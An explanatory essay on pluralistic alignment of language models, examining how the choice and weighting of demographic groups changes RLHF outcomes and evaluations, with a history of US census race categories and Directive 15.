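# Who defines the groups in pluralistic AI alignment, and what follows from the choice

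## What pluralistic alignment is and why it needs groups

Pluralistic alignment is an area of AI research that tries to make AI systems reflect the differing views of many people. Alignment means shaping what a system does to fit human goals and values. Most alignment methods aim at a single target, roughly what people on the whole prefer, which works tolerably where people agree. But people often disagree about religion and immigration, and also about smaller things like whether a school should take away a pupil's phone. The research mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer who wants such a model to reflect many views has to specify whose views, usually by naming groups of people.

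### How human judgments get into a model

A language model is first trained on a very large collection of text. After that it can continue a passage but is poor at answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model given a sentence to complete about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order and a treaty on plant breeding.

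Developers fix this in a second phase, post-training. The technique that made ChatGPT a success was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert breaks into three steps. Developers first train the model on example answers so that it learns to respond to questions. They then show people, called raters or labelers, several answers to the same prompt and ask which are better. These choices are used to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

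OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, relied on about 40 raters, most of them English speakers. Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *Large Language Models* that InstructGPT's developers said this group did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training, and AI models supply some of the feedback that people once gave. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models as unknown. He also lists as open questions who the human raters are and whether their disagreements are noise or information.

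### What pooling does to disagreement

The reward model normally receives the prompt and the answer but nothing about the person who judged it. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the two scores, *u(a)* and *u(b)*:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

Suppose 55 of every 100 raters choose *a* over *b*. Under the formula, *a* scores only about 0.2 higher than *b*, whether everyone is slightly unsure or 55 people firmly want *a* and 45 firmly want *b*.

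The last step of RLHF then widens the gap, and can turn a narrow majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal solution. The tuned model's probability for an answer is the original model's probability multiplied by *e* to the power (β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. If the original model gave *a* and *b* equally often, the tuned model gives *a* 55% of the time at β = 1, matching the raters, but about 88% at β = 10 and about 98% at β = 20.

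"Averaging", the usual word for this, is a little loose, because the procedure is more like an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled comparisons rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often, on average, people prefer them to the alternatives. In their example, a company has a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions, and it asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little and poorer students lose a great deal, because Borda count ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose.

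In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses on five-point scales. Raters gave the same response different scores in about 85% of cases. That is a low bar for disagreement, since even a 4 and a 5 count as different, and the prompts were about gender and chosen partly to provoke. I think a smaller exercise in Malaysia, where raters could accept as many responses as they liked, is more telling.

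Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked three people per prompt to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three raters, so a procedure that keeps only the top response would discard an answer most raters accepted. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. The study shows that this loss happens, but with only 20 participants and three raters per prompt, it can't establish how common it is.

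Tuned models give narrower answers than people. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models answer World Values Survey questions as particular respondents from twelve countries, then divided the spread of the models' answers by the spread of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 would mean the spreads matched. Before post-training, one model's answers varied more than the real ones, with a ratio of 1.22. After the first stage of post-training, its ratio was 0.59, with almost no gain in accuracy. Every post-trained model in the comparison scored below 1. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a similar loss of resemblance to human behaviour across model families and sizes.

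### Three kinds of pluralism

Post-training is meant to remove some of the variety in a model's responses, since nobody wants a model that gives dangerous advice in proportion to its popularity. Deciding which variety to keep is difficult. *Position*, a roadmap for the field by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), proposed three answers, which require quite different behaviour.

A survey question about cellphones in schools shows the difference. Between May 26 and June 1, 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked 9,750 American adults about banning cellphones for middle and high school students. *Support for school cellphone bans continues to rise* reports that 48% support a ban for the entire school day and 43% oppose it, while about 9% were unsure or gave no answer. A ban only during class is far more popular, with 77% in support and 18% opposed.

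An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Asked about phones in school, the model would lay out the case for an all-day ban, for a ban in class only, and for no ban. If the range is badly drawn, the model creates false balance by presenting a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one.

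In steerable pluralism, the model answers from a perspective that someone names. The perspective can be a value or a school of thought, but it is often a group. A user might ask how young American adults see the all-day ban, and a faithful answer would reflect the lower support that Pew Research Center found among the youngest adults. A test of faithfulness needs evidence from actual young adults, because the words "young adult" may change the model's answer only by producing a caricature.

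Post-training can damage this ability too. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of six cultural value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models came to favour that side by default and got worse at arguing for or choosing the other side on request. They failed mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and only a small share of the failures were outright refusals.

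Under distributional pluralism, a model should give the same spread of answers as a population. If asked about the all-day ban 100 times, it should support the ban about 48 times, oppose it about 43 times and be unsure the rest of the time. This is useful for a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying for one, but less so for a person seeking advice, because each user sees only one of those answers.

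Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the distributional target as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

The vertical bar means "given", *x* is the question, *y* is one possible answer, and *g* is the group whose views the model should match. *P_H*, on the right, is the probability that a human in that group gives that answer, which researchers estimate from the share of survey respondents who gave it. *P_M*, on the left, is the probability that the model gives it under the same conditions. The sign ≈ means the two should be close for every answer, not just the most popular one. If *x* is the question about the all-day ban, *y* is "support" and *g* is US adults, *P_H* is about 0.48.

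The right-hand side is undefined until someone chooses *g*. A pollster cannot compute a share without deciding whom to count, and even "everyone" could mean US adults, all users of a chatbot or all living people. The choice can also determine whether a model passes. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one with 80% in favour of some option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' views still gets the overall figure of 50% right, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

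### Categories, groups, taxonomies and partitions

Discussions of *g* tend to conflate categories with groups, among other things. Malaysia's official statistics, for example, use four broad ethnic labels: Malay, Chinese, Indian and Other. Each label is a category that a form or dataset offers for sorting people, and a group is the people to whom somebody applies it. Chua and colleagues note that "Other" includes diverse indigenous communities across the peninsula, Sabah and Sarawak. These communities need not think of themselves as one people just because they share a category.

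A taxonomy is the full list of categories together with the rules for assigning people to them, such as whether an official or the person decides. The US federal standard for race and ethnicity data, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, is one example. A partition is a taxonomy that puts every person in exactly one group. The four Malaysian labels form a partition if everyone must tick one box. If the child of a Malay mother and a Chinese father may tick two, the same labels no longer form a partition.

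When each person belongs to exactly one group, the views of the whole population are the average of the groups' views, weighted by each group's share of the people. Overlapping groups can't be combined this way. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 youth survey by the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian pollster, on whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) or treat all races and religions equally. The country split 49% to 48%. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians wanted equal treatment. A Malay from Sarawak, in East Malaysia, belongs to both groups, so adding them would count that person twice. Opinion was also divided within each group, with more than a quarter of Malay respondents not backing the privileges.

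### Where the choice of groups enters

Most work on pluralistic alignment already uses groups. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they pursue and the people they compare models with. They counted papers with several targets more than once, which gave 38 entries. Of these, 31 compare models with countries, regions or demographic subgroups, and 7 with a whole population.

In Overton pluralism, the choice of group determines whose support counts when deciding which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. If the minimum were 20% of US adults, opposition to any school phone ban, even one limited to class, would be excluded, because only 18% of adults in the Pew survey hold that view. It might well meet the minimum among the students whose phones are at stake, but Pew surveyed only adults.

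Steerable pluralism requires someone to list the labels a model will respond to. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that developers will want to exclude some perspectives, such as hateful ones, and that any selection may be arbitrary. They also warn that broad labels hide differences among the people they cover. If a model can answer only as a Malay, Chinese, Indian or "Other" Malaysian, it cannot give a user from one of Sabah's indigenous peoples an answer specific to their group.

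Distributional pluralism needs a population to match, and a general chatbot has no obvious one. Sorensen and colleagues ask "who is the target distribution?" and leave the question open. Few researchers have yet trained a model toward such a target, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026). One earlier method it describes uses a separate model for each community and combines the models' answers, weighting them by each community's share of the population, such as the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. The method assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. It also assumes that party is the right way to divide Americans, though age or religion would give different communities and weights.

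None of the three definitions specifies which groups to use, so someone has to choose them. This raises the questions of who chooses and what would change if they chose differently.

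## How changing the groups changes the result

Take 100 people with fixed opinions. Sixty belong to group X, and 80% of them favour option A. Forty belong to group Y, and 20% of them favour it. To get one figure for everybody, a developer combines the groups' answers:

$$P_H(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g \, P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

The group weight *w_g* is how much group *g*'s answers count, and the weights add up to one. If each group's weight is its share of the people, the result is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%, which matches the 56 people who favour A. If the two groups count equally, the result is 50%.

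Now someone divides Y into Y1, with 30 people, 10% of whom favour A, and Y2, with 10 people, half of whom favour A. The two groups still have eight supporters between them, so population weights still give 56%. Equal weights now give (80 + 10 + 50) / 3 = 46.7%. Under a rule that adopts any option with more than half the weighted support, A has gone from a tie to a defeat, although 56 of the 100 people favour it.

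Equal weights give every group the same influence, so a person in a small group counts for more. After the split, each member of Y2 has 1/30 of the total weight, six times the 1/180 that each member of X has. Splitting a group can change the result even when both halves have the same mix of views. If X is cut into two halves, each 80% in favour, and Y is left whole, equal weights give 60% in favour. The US Senate also weights groups equally, so a state that became two states would gain two seats. People choose such rules to stop large groups from drowning out small ones, but the rules also give an advantage to whoever defines the groups.

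### The worst-off group

Some methods avoid averaging across groups and pick the response that is best for whichever group does worst. Suppose a chatbot can give one of two responses, and each person rates them from 0 to 1. The average ratings are:

| Response | X (60 people) | Y (40) | Y1 (30) | Y2 (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| R2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

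With groups X and Y, the lowest group score is 0.50 for R1 and 0.60 for R2, so R2 wins. Splitting Y into Y1 and Y2, without changing anyone's rating, lowers these scores to 0.35 for R1 and 0.21 for R2, so R1 wins.

Y's score is the weighted average of the scores of Y1 and Y2, so at least one of them must score no higher than Y. Splitting a group can therefore never raise a response's worst-group score, but it can lower the score more for some responses than for others. Here the split lowers R1's score by 0.15 and R2's by 0.39, which reverses the choice. If everyone is in one group, the rule picks the response with the highest average, which is R1, and if each person is a separate group, it picks the response whose lowest individual score is highest. Depending on the taxonomy, "protect the worst-off group" can mean either of these or anything in between.

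The result assumes that everyone gets the same response. Finer groups can help if a model can tailor its responses to each group. If it can identify only X and Y, it does best by giving R1 to X and R2 to Y, which leaves Y2 at 0.21. If it can also identify Y2, it can give those ten people R1, which raises their score to 0.35. The reported worst-group score falls from 0.60 to 0.35 even though Y2 is better off, because the earlier score did not measure Y2 separately.

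### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied a worst-group rule to language model training. Their method uses a separate reward model for each group. Each step adjusts the language model to raise whichever group's reward is currently lowest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Preference data often lack group labels, so an algorithm can first sort people into preference clusters, groups who answer alike. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains the reward models and repeats. The developer has to fix the number of clusters in advance.

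In a small test on film reviews, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive reviews and 20% for short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews and ignored length, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the raters. When two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices correctly 67% and 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second. These tests make a good case against pooling the groups' preferences, but their design favored the method, because the experimenters built two groups with clearly different tastes and, in the larger test, told the algorithm to look for two.

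Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, dropped the reward model and trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They add the group's name to the prompt and solve

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{g} L(\pi, D_g)$$

where *π* is the model, *D_g* is group *g*'s data and *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the group's choices. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for every group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so that later steps favour the group. The group weights come out of the training itself, and population shares don't determine them.

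Ramesh and colleagues tested a rule that prioritizes the worst-off group, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The loss for the worst-off country fell, and so did the gap between the best and worst countries. But the training pairs treated each country's most common answer as the preferred one and a random other answer as the rejected one. The rule therefore doesn't protect an Indian with a minority opinion, and may leave that person worse off when India is the country being prioritized. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that the rule may be "overly conservative" and lower average performance.

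The way a group is defined can also cause a high loss. If 90% of a group prefer the same answer to a question, the loss can fall to about 0.33. If a category combines two peoples of equal size who want opposite things, the loss can't fall below about 0.69, and the algorithm keeps adding weight to the group even though it can't satisfy both peoples. If the two peoples have separate labels, the loss for each can approach zero.

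Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (October 2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, object to the worst-group rule on related grounds. They argue that limiting the largest loss does little for a group whose loss is below the maximum but could be much lower. Their method allows overlapping groups and compares each group's result with the best it could get from a single policy designed for that group alone. A policy here assigns a probability to each possible response.

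The new method was tested on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, coffee expertise and working from home. For the worst-served group, a policy designed for that group would have given 8% more satisfaction than the new method did. The gap was 28% for a standard method that treats everyone alike, and only 12% for serving the four coffees at random. The standard method raised average satisfaction across the whole population but lowered it in several groups.

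I think this is a better target than the largest loss because it doesn't penalise a model for disagreement that no policy could resolve. It still depends on the list of groups. The guarantee covers only groups that someone names beforehand, and Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. The standard is also easy to meet for a badly divided group, since no single policy would please its members much.

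Other successors deal with problems that finer groups make worse. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities. MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% to serve both groups roughly equally, because a smaller group supplies too few comparisons to train its own reward model. Y2, with 10% of the people, would be too small. SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's data to learn traits that all groups share, and a group's own data to learn how much that group cares about each trait. It beat MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20% in win rate, the share of direct comparisons a model wins.

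*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) changes how answers are scored during training. A common training algorithm scores each answer relative to others in the same batch. The new version scores it relative to past rewards for the same preference group, so that groups with different typical rewards don't distort each other's training. Wang, Peters and colleagues report faster training and higher rewards. The credit an answer receives still depends on which group the developer has assigned, even though the method isn't a worst-group rule.

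### One set of groups, three sets of weights

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a country would answer a survey question without using any survey answers. It compares different group weights while keeping the groups and the model's predictions the same.

The method starts with age and gender, using only two age bands, 15 to 64 and 65 or over. It then uses a language model to select which of education, religion and ethnicity, if any, also matter for the question. It forms every combination of the chosen attributes and multiplies their population shares to get each group's weight. If 50% of a country is male and 30% has a degree, men with degrees get a weight of 15%. This assumes the attributes are unrelated, which is often false, so a language model also removes combinations it rates as unlikely to exist. About a third of the original combinations remain,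 with a median of 16 groups per question and country.

For each group, a model generates a typical person and up to three opinions that person might hold. A model then predicts an answer distribution for each opinion. The method averages these distributions within each group, then across groups.

In one worked example, 29 groups of Belgians answer a question about Germany's influence in the European Union. The largest group, Christian men aged 15 to 64 with higher education, has a population weight of about 11.7%, and the smallest has about 0.016%. Under equal weights, each group counts for 3.4%, so the smallest group's influence grows more than 200-fold.

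The list has no group for Muslims with higher education or for Muslims aged 65 or over. The multiplication step would give Muslims aged 15 to 64 with higher education about 2% of the total, more than several groups that stayed on the list. The language model evidently filtered out the missing groups as implausible. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this filter can exclude real minorities, and here it changed the taxonomy before any weighting began.

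The method was tested on 28,763 question-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with real answer shares by country. The table gives the distance between predicted and actual answers, from zero (a perfect match) to a maximum of about 0.83. The last column shows a version that generated several opinions from the country and question alone, without demographic groups.

| Model | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights | No groups |
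|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 | 0.3015 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 | 0.3114 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 | 0.3058 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 | 0.3147 |

When there are many groups, inverse weighting is nearly the same as equal weighting, because each group's weight is proportional to one minus its population share, and those numbers are all close to one. In the Belgian example, the inverse weights range only from about 3.2% to 3.6%.

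Equal weights did slightly better than population weights, even though the method is meant to match a population. Population weights would give exactly the right total if the group predictions and population shares were both correct, so the advantage of equal weights must come from errors in one or both.

Wu and colleagues found that groups with larger weights tended to have larger errors, so population weighting gave more influence to worse predictions. The correlation was weak, at most 0.06 on GlobalOpinionQA and 0.14 on a subset about health and the environment. They also measured each group's error against the whole country's answers, so a group that disagrees with the rest of the country would count as badly predicted even if the model predicted its answers exactly. They don't claim that equal weighting is best in general, and their result doesn't show that it is fairer.

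Removing the groups worsened the results more than changing the weights did. Demographic groups therefore helped on this test, but only when the method also represented disagreement within each group. When it generated only one opinion per group, its distance under equal weights rose to between 0.306 and 0.396, which was worse for all four models than using no groups.

The choice of attributes mattered most on the health and environment questions. When the method used all five attributes for every question instead of choosing among them, it did worse than with no groups at all. The distance under equal weights was between 0.348 and 0.398 with all five attributes and between 0.283 and 0.325 without groups, for the same countries, questions and models.

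### Errors that coarse groups hide

A model can match a population exactly while getting every group in it wrong, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that swaps the views of two equally sized groups. They measure the error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer shares. In their example, the distance is 0 for the population and 0.6 for each group.

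Checking each group catches this error, but the same error can occur within a group. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of X favours A, and 20% of both Y1 and Y2. These predictions are exactly right for X, for Y as a whole and for all 100 people. But the true figures are 10% for Y1 and 50% for Y2, so the distances are 0.1 and 0.3. An auditor who checked only X and Y would give this model a perfect score.

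The distance for a whole group is never greater than the weighted average of the distances for its parts, because overestimates in one part can cancel underestimates in another. Merging groups can therefore hide errors, and splitting them either reveals more error or leaves the average unchanged.

Real results fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues used individual survey records to reconstruct the actual answers of about 79% of their demographic groups. For one of the models, the average distance from the actual answers was 0.21 for countries and 0.27 for the groups within them. Some of the difference may be sampling error, since small groups have few respondents. *MixDPO* (2026) also reports that overall alignment scores can hide differences between subgroups, because the most common kinds of comparison dominate them.

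The dividing lines between groups can be especially arbitrary for something continuous, like skin tone. The method in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) looks for the lines that make measured discrimination differ most between groups, which helps find unfairness in face analysis. A company that wanted its system to look fair could instead look for the lines that make those differences smallest.

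### What population weights leave open

Weighting groups by population avoids the reversal in the opening example, because 56 of the 100 people favour A however finely someone divides them. A developer who needs only the total can therefore use these weights without worrying about the categories.

Adding an attribute to the taxonomy can also change the total if the groups overlap or leave people out, or if their population shares are inaccurate. Wu and colleagues estimate the share of each combined group by multiplying the shares of its attributes, which can be badly wrong. Suppose half a country is religious, half has a degree, and no religious person has one. Multiplication gives each of the four combinations 25%, although two of them are empty and the other two each contain half the country.

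When a model is steered to answer as a named group, its answer depends on how the groups are defined. If the only groups are X and Y, someone in Y2 who asks for their group's view gets an answer based on Y's 20% support for A, even though support within Y2 is 50%. Weighting groups by population doesn't correct this, because the answer doesn't combine groups.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models to answer as 13 different groups. It combined divorced, separated and widowed people to make the groups large enough, so the models can't give an answer specific to widowed people. Equal amounts of data and training also produced unequal gains across groups. This doesn't prove that the procedure was unfair, because some groups may have started further from the model's usual answers or disagreed more among themselves.

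Changing the groups can also change an Overton-pluralistic model's coverage, meaning which views it includes. Suppose the five people in Y2 who don't favour A hold a view, C, that nobody else holds. C has 5% support overall, 12.5% in Y and 50% in Y2. If a model includes any view with at least 25% support in some group, it excludes C when the groups are X and Y but includes it when Y2 is its own group. Applying the threshold to the whole population would stop the grouping from affecting coverage, but it would exclude C in both cases.

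Weighting groups by population also requires someone to have counted them. Wu and colleagues took their population shares from the CIA World Factbook, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and Wikipedia pages that draw partly on national censuses. A developer who relies on such figures can weight only the groups that those sources count, as those sources define them.

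## How the US government's race categories were made and remade

Population shares by race in the United States come mainly from the federal government, especially the census. *Counting Race* (Mandapat et al., 2025) describes how every census since 1790 has recorded race, but rarely in the same way. The list changed because specific people and institutions, including a slaveholding doctor and the Mexican government, wanted it changed.

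### Slavery and race science in the early census

The Constitution requires a count every ten years to divide the seats in the House of Representatives among the states. In 1790 an enslaved person counted as three fifths of a free one, so the government needed separate totals for free and enslaved people. The census also separated white people from other free people, which the seat formula did not require. Its five categories were free white males aged 16 and over, free white males under 16, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. Mandapat and colleagues trace the categories to the politics and social hierarchies of the new country.

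The enumerators who collected the information decided each person's category by looking at them. According to *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, they put free people of mixed white and other parentage under "all other free persons". This was an early residual category, whose members had nothing in common except being free and not counting as white.

The 1850 census added "mulatto", a term for people of mixed Black and white ancestry. Part of the pressure for racial detail came from Josiah Nott, a doctor and slaveholder who believed that the races had separate origins. *History Counts* (Nobles, 2000) explains that he and his allies saw Black and white people as different species and expected mulattoes, as hybrids, to have fewer children and die younger than people of "pure" race. Nott lobbied senators for census questions that could supply proof. Many American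 scholars disputed the theory at the time, but enumerators still used the category in most censuses until 1920.

Congress asked for finer grades of Black ancestry in the 1890 census. A "quadroon" had one Black grandparent and an "octoroon" one Black great-grandparent. *Policies of Racial Classification and the Politics of Racial Inequality* (Hochschild and Weaver, 2007) gives the published totals as 6,337,980 "negroes", 956,989 "mulattoes", 105,135 "quadroons" and 69,936 "octoroons". The last three groups made up about 15% of the combined total.

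Enumerators could hardly check anyone's great-grandparents, so these figures are less exact than they look. Saperstein and Gullickson (2013), in *A "Mulatto Escape Hatch" in the United States*, used records linking the same people across censuses between 1870 and 1920, and found substantial movement between "black" and "mulatto". A person's ancestry can't change, so the movement must have come from how people presented themselves or how enumerators saw them.

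The categories "quadroon" and "octoroon", which were meant to measure fractions of Black ancestry, lasted for one census. *Who The Census Misses* (Mithani and Samuels, 2021) describes their purpose as justifying discrimination against Black Americans. By 1930 the census had also dropped "mulatto", and enumerators recorded anyone of mixed Black and white ancestry as "Negro", however small the known Black fraction.

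### "Mexican" becomes a race for one census

Immigration also led to new categories. *Racial Reorganization and the United States Census 1850-1930* (Hochschild and Powell, 2008) connects changes in the categories during those years to demographic upheaval. A Census Bureau timeline shows some of the results. "Other" first appeared as a race in 1910. "Hindu", which covered people from India whatever their religion, and "Korean" were separate races until the Bureau omitted them in 1950. That year it also changed "Indian" to "American Indian" to avoid confusion with people from India.

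The census added "Mexican" to its list of races in 1930, having previously counted Mexicans as white. The change affected citizenship because US law at the time limited naturalisation largely to people who were white or of African descent. According to Mithani and Samuels, the Mexican government lobbied for its emigrants to count as white again, which would restore their eligibility, and the 1940 census dropped the category and went back to counting them as white.

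The withdrawal protected Mexican Americans' legal standing but removed the most direct way to count them. Anyone who later wanted to show that this group was poorer than other white people, or less likely to get certain jobs, had no national figure to start from.

### Self-identification and the Hispanic question

For most of the census's history, enumerators decided each person's race. This began to change in 1960, when the Census Bureau mailed out forms for households to fill in, and by 1970 most households were answering for themselves. The change had more to do with the cost and accuracy of the count than with a right to define one's own race, but it moved the decision from an official to the person, or at least to whoever in the household filled in the form.

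Mexican American and Puerto Rican organisations were meanwhile campaigning for a count of their communities. They argued that figures for "white" people concealed poverty and discrimination, and that a government without numbers would do little about either. The White House adopted the idea and instructed the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Census Bureau, to add a question to the 1970 form. The question asked about a person's "origin or descent" and offered the choices Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban, Central or South American, Other Spanish, and none of these.

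In 1970 the Bureau asked only a sample of households about Spanish origin. In 1976 Congress passed a law requiring federal agencies to collect and publish data on Americans of Spanish origin, and in 1980 the Bureau asked everyone. The campaigners had asked to be counted without giving up their legal status as white, and a question separate from race made that possible. Later respondents had more trouble with the separate questions.

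### Directive 15 and its civil rights purpose

By the 1970s federal agencies had new duties to enforce civil rights laws, and they needed comparable figures to do so. For example, an agency that suspected an employer of turning away Black applicants had to compare the employer's workforce with the workers available locally, and the comparison would fail if the employer and the census defined "Black" differently.

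The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets federal statistical standards, issued Directive 15 in 1977 to make the definitions of race categories uniform. OMB developed the standard with other agencies (Office of Management and Budget, 2024). The standard covered the census, household surveys and administrative forms.

The table shows the categories in all three versions. Each row follows one of the 1977 categories to its successors.

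| 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | American Indian or Alaska Native | American Indian or Alaska Native |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Asian; Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | Asian; Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
| Black | Black or African American | Black or African American |
| White | White | White; Middle Eastern or North African |
| Hispanic origin, separate from race | Hispanic or Latino, separate from race | Hispanic or Latino, in the same question |

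The 1977 version had four races and a separate ethnicity item that classified everyone as of Hispanic origin or not. A person could be recorded as Black and Hispanic, or white and Hispanic, but not as two races. For people of mixed origin, agencies were to use "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community," a rule quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026).

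This rule assigned each person to exactly one of the four races, and it let other people decide which one. The daughter of a Black father and a white mother was Black if her neighbours regarded her as Black, even if she saw herself differently. The rule suited its purpose, though it sounds high-handed now, because an employer who discriminates acts on what he sees, not on how an applicant would fill in a form. Some commenters on the 2024 revision similarly argued that an observer's judgment measures perceived race and is not always worse than self-identification.

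### More than one race

Criticism of the 1977 categories grew after the 1990 census, mainly because they no longer fitted an increasingly diverse population. OMB revised them in 1997, most importantly by letting people choose more than one race. It also made self-identification the preferred method, though it still allowed observers to classify people where that was more practical.

Respondents could now choose one or more of five races, so the categories were no longer mutually exclusive. This allowed 31 possible answers, or 62 when each was split into Hispanic and not Hispanic. The census also offered "Some Other Race", a residual category that was not one of OMB's, which raised the number to 126.

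Some users of the data could not work with 126 groups. In 2000 OMB issued guidance for civil rights enforcement that assigned some people who had reported several races to a single category. OMB rescinded the guidance in 2024.

OMB also split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into two categories. The much larger Asian population had largely determined the combined figures, and separate figures for Native Hawaiians or Samoans were hard to recover from them. The split would also change any calculation that weights races equally. Asians and Pacific Islanders together would have one quarter of the total weight under the 1977 list and two fifths under the 1997 list, even if their numbers stayed the same.

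OMB also considered adding a Middle Eastern category in 1997, but left it for further research because people could not agree on whether to define it by language, geography or something else. Lebanese and Egyptian Americans therefore stayed in the white category.

### How the multiracial population more than tripled

The census recorded about 9 million Americans, or 2.9%, with two or more races in 2010, and 33.8 million, or 10.2%, in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to improvements in question design, coding and processing, and says demographic change also contributed, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026).

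A rough calculation supports the Bureau's account. The percentages imply that the total population grew from about 310 million in 2010 to 331 million in 2020, or by a little over 20 million, while the multiracial count rose by almost 25 million. Births and immigration can't plausibly explain that increase, so millions of people who were already in the country in 2010 must have been counted under one race that year and under several in 2020.

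Some of them may have changed their answers. But the Bureau can also change a person's recorded race by how it codes what they write. The 2020 form, unlike the 2010 form, invited people who ticked "White" or "Black" to write in their origins. If someone ticks "White" and writes "Mexican" on the line below, a coder can leave the answer as white alone or add "Some Other Race", which counts that person as multiracial.

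Both censuses used the 1997 standards, with the same official races and the same option to choose several, but the Bureau had changed its rules for turning answers into categories. A developer who weighted groups by census shares would have given multiracial Americans about three and a half times as much influence with the 2020 figures as with the 2010 ones. The Bureau calls the new procedures an improvement. If it is right, as it may well be, the 2010 figure was too low and the multiracial population grew less than the two figures suggest. Because "a substantial share" is not a number, nobody can subtract the effect of the new procedures to find the demographic change.

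### Why OMB combined race and ethnicity

Many people who answered the separate Hispanic question did not recognise themselves in any of the races that followed, and the problem was growing. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of Hispanic respondents, more than 23 million people, either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. "Some Other Race" was meant for a few leftover cases, but it had become one of the largest race categories in the country. The Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force (2026), a non-partisan network of census specialists, points out that the category reached 15.1% of all respondents, and that more than 90% of the people in it were Hispanic.

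The Census Bureau had been testing a remedy for years, a single question that listed "Hispanic" among the races. An experiment alongside the 2010 census, covering about 500,000 housing units, compared this combined question with separate ones on race and Hispanic origin. More people answered the combined question, and fewer chose "Some Other Race". The 2015 National Content Test covered about 1.2 million housing units, with follow-up interviews in about 75,000 cases. A combined question with detailed checkboxes reduced the share choosing "Some Other Race" to about 1%, while the shares for Black, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents did not change significantly. A 2016 test on the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey, gave consistent results.

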